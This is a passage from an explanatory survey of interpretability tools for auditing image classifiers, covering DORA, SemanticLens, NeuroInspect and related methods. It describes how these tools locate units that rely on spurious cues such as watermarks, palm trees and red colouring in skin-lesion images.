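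Sorting by length could produce forks by itself. If two lists of activations have the same length and point at right angles to each other, the distance between them is √2 times that length. At a length of 600, the distance is 849, and at a length of 800 it is 1,131. In one setting, the clustering program treated points as neighbours if they were within 1,000 of each other. It could therefore join the two directions among the shorter lists and separate them among the longer ones, producing a fork. The two branches would still represent different features, but the fork would not show that the network treats those features in any special way.

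Rathore and colleagues also examined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A graph of its last layer has a node containing both horses and deer, which divides into a branch for each, and no earlier layer shows such a clear division. They suggest that this could help people decide where to widen a network or which training images to add, but they did not try it. They warn that users may adjust the settings until the graph shows what they hoped to see. They tried the program with a machine learning expert on language models, but did not test whether it helps people diagnose image classifiers.

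### Placing the units on a map

Some systems use UMAP to draw a map on which each dot is a unit, as in an M-PHATE plot. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) place two units close together if each responds to the images that most activate the other. The images can be photographs or feature visualizations, and with feature visualizations the method can work without a dataset.

Suppose that unit A's images give average activations of 10 in A and 8 in B, while unit B's images give 6 in A and 9 in B. The program compares the pairs (10, 8) and (6, 9) using the angle θ between them:

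distance = √((1 − cos θ)/2)

This gives a distance of 0.15. If neither unit responded to the other's images, the pairs would be (10, 0) and (0, 9), and the distance would be 0.71. The measure therefore separates units that respond to opposite things, whereas Rauber and colleagues' plots of units put them in the same place.

In a ResNet18, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were unexpectedly close, and the photographs that strongly activated both outputs had watermarks. The top-activating images for "broom" alone would have included some watermarked photographs, but comparing the two classes makes it easier to see that the watermarks matter, since brooms and safes have little else in common.

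One unit in a CLIP network seems to respond to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that most activate the unit are misleading, but a synthetic image made by feature visualization shows the theme clearly.

Bykov and colleagues also look for units that are far from all the others, on the theory that these often detect spurious cues. They report that the method finds deliberately planted odd units, and that its distances generally match people's judgements of similarity. They acknowledge that some isolated units detect something unusual but relevant to the task. The watermark example shows that a spurious cue can instead make units unusually close. The distances themselves, which Bykov and colleagues use, are better for finding isolated units than a UMAP plot, which can hide outliers.

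In *Summit* (2019), each dot on the UMAP plot represents a whole class, and choosing one opens a graph of the channels that matter for that class. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) gives every unit a fixed place on a page and shows how active the units are for a group of images. The researchers tried it on toy problems with planted labelling errors, such as a Fashion-MNIST test set in which they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts as trousers.

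### Auditing a classifier by meaning

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for auditing classifiers that arranges units by what their images show. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute behind it, lists the paper as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. For each unit, SemanticLens takes about 30 top-activating images, crops them to the parts that matter and runs the crops through a CLIP model. It then averages CLIP's representations to get the unit's position in CLIP's space. UMAP can draw the units as a map, and because CLIP also represents text, an auditor can search for units by typing a phrase such as "watermark".

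Dreyer and colleagues used it to audit how a ResNet50 recognises an ox. They listed valid features, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. A unit's score for each list is its highest similarity to any phrase on that list, minus its similarity to an empty phrase. If a unit's similarity is 0.30 to "palm tree", 0.18 to "curved horns" and 0.20 to the empty phrase, it scores 0.10 as spurious and −0.02 as valid. The program also estimates how much each unit contributes to the "ox" score, so the auditor can ignore units that hardly affect that score.

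Searching with a list of phrases can find only what somebody thought to include, so Dreyer and colleagues also looked at the images for important units that matched none of their phrases. These units responded to palm trees, watermarks and people whom the researchers describe as Indian, all of which occur with oxen in the training photographs. The search by meaning and the estimates of importance reduced the number of units to look at, and a person recognised the cues by looking at the neuron pictures.

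To test their findings, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures containing an Indian person, a palm tree, a cart or all three, and compared the "ox" logits with those for real photographs of oxen. When the generated pictures contained only one of these, a random ox photograph had a higher "ox" logit than a random generated picture more than 98% of the time. With all three together, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for over half of the pictures. The network does respond to these cues, but ranking "ox" in the top five is a much weaker effect than making it the top label.

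The audit found some reliance on spurious or background features in each of 26 other classes, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These results depend on which features the auditor lists as valid, and on how similar features are in CLIP, which may differ from how similar they are in the network. Dreyer and colleagues point out that CLIP could place a detector for zebra stripes next to one for a striped fish, although a classifier would need to distinguish them. The method also uses only real images from a dataset, so it would probably miss a trigger that appears in none of them.

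*NeuroInspect* (2023) uses the network's errors to choose which units to visualize. It finds the five penultimate-layer units that contribute most to each mistake, ranks units by how often they appear in these sets of five, and makes pictures of the top-ranked ones. This avoids spending time on spurious units that do no harm in the available images, but it requires images that the network misclassifies.

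*From What to How* (2025) describes an audit of a skin-cancer classifier and a repair that followed. The audit examined components inside the network and suggested that the classifier treated red colouring as evidence against melanoma. The researchers changed the amount of red in the test images and measured accuracy again.

| Images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5 | 59.9 |
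| Other | 68.1 | 82.8 |

The average of the two rows falls only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden most of the problem. When the researchers augmented the training data to counter the cue, the same kind of colour change lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. Acting on the audit therefore had a measured benefit, but the experiment did not test whether a data plot, or a doctor reviewing the misclassified images, would have led to the same repair.
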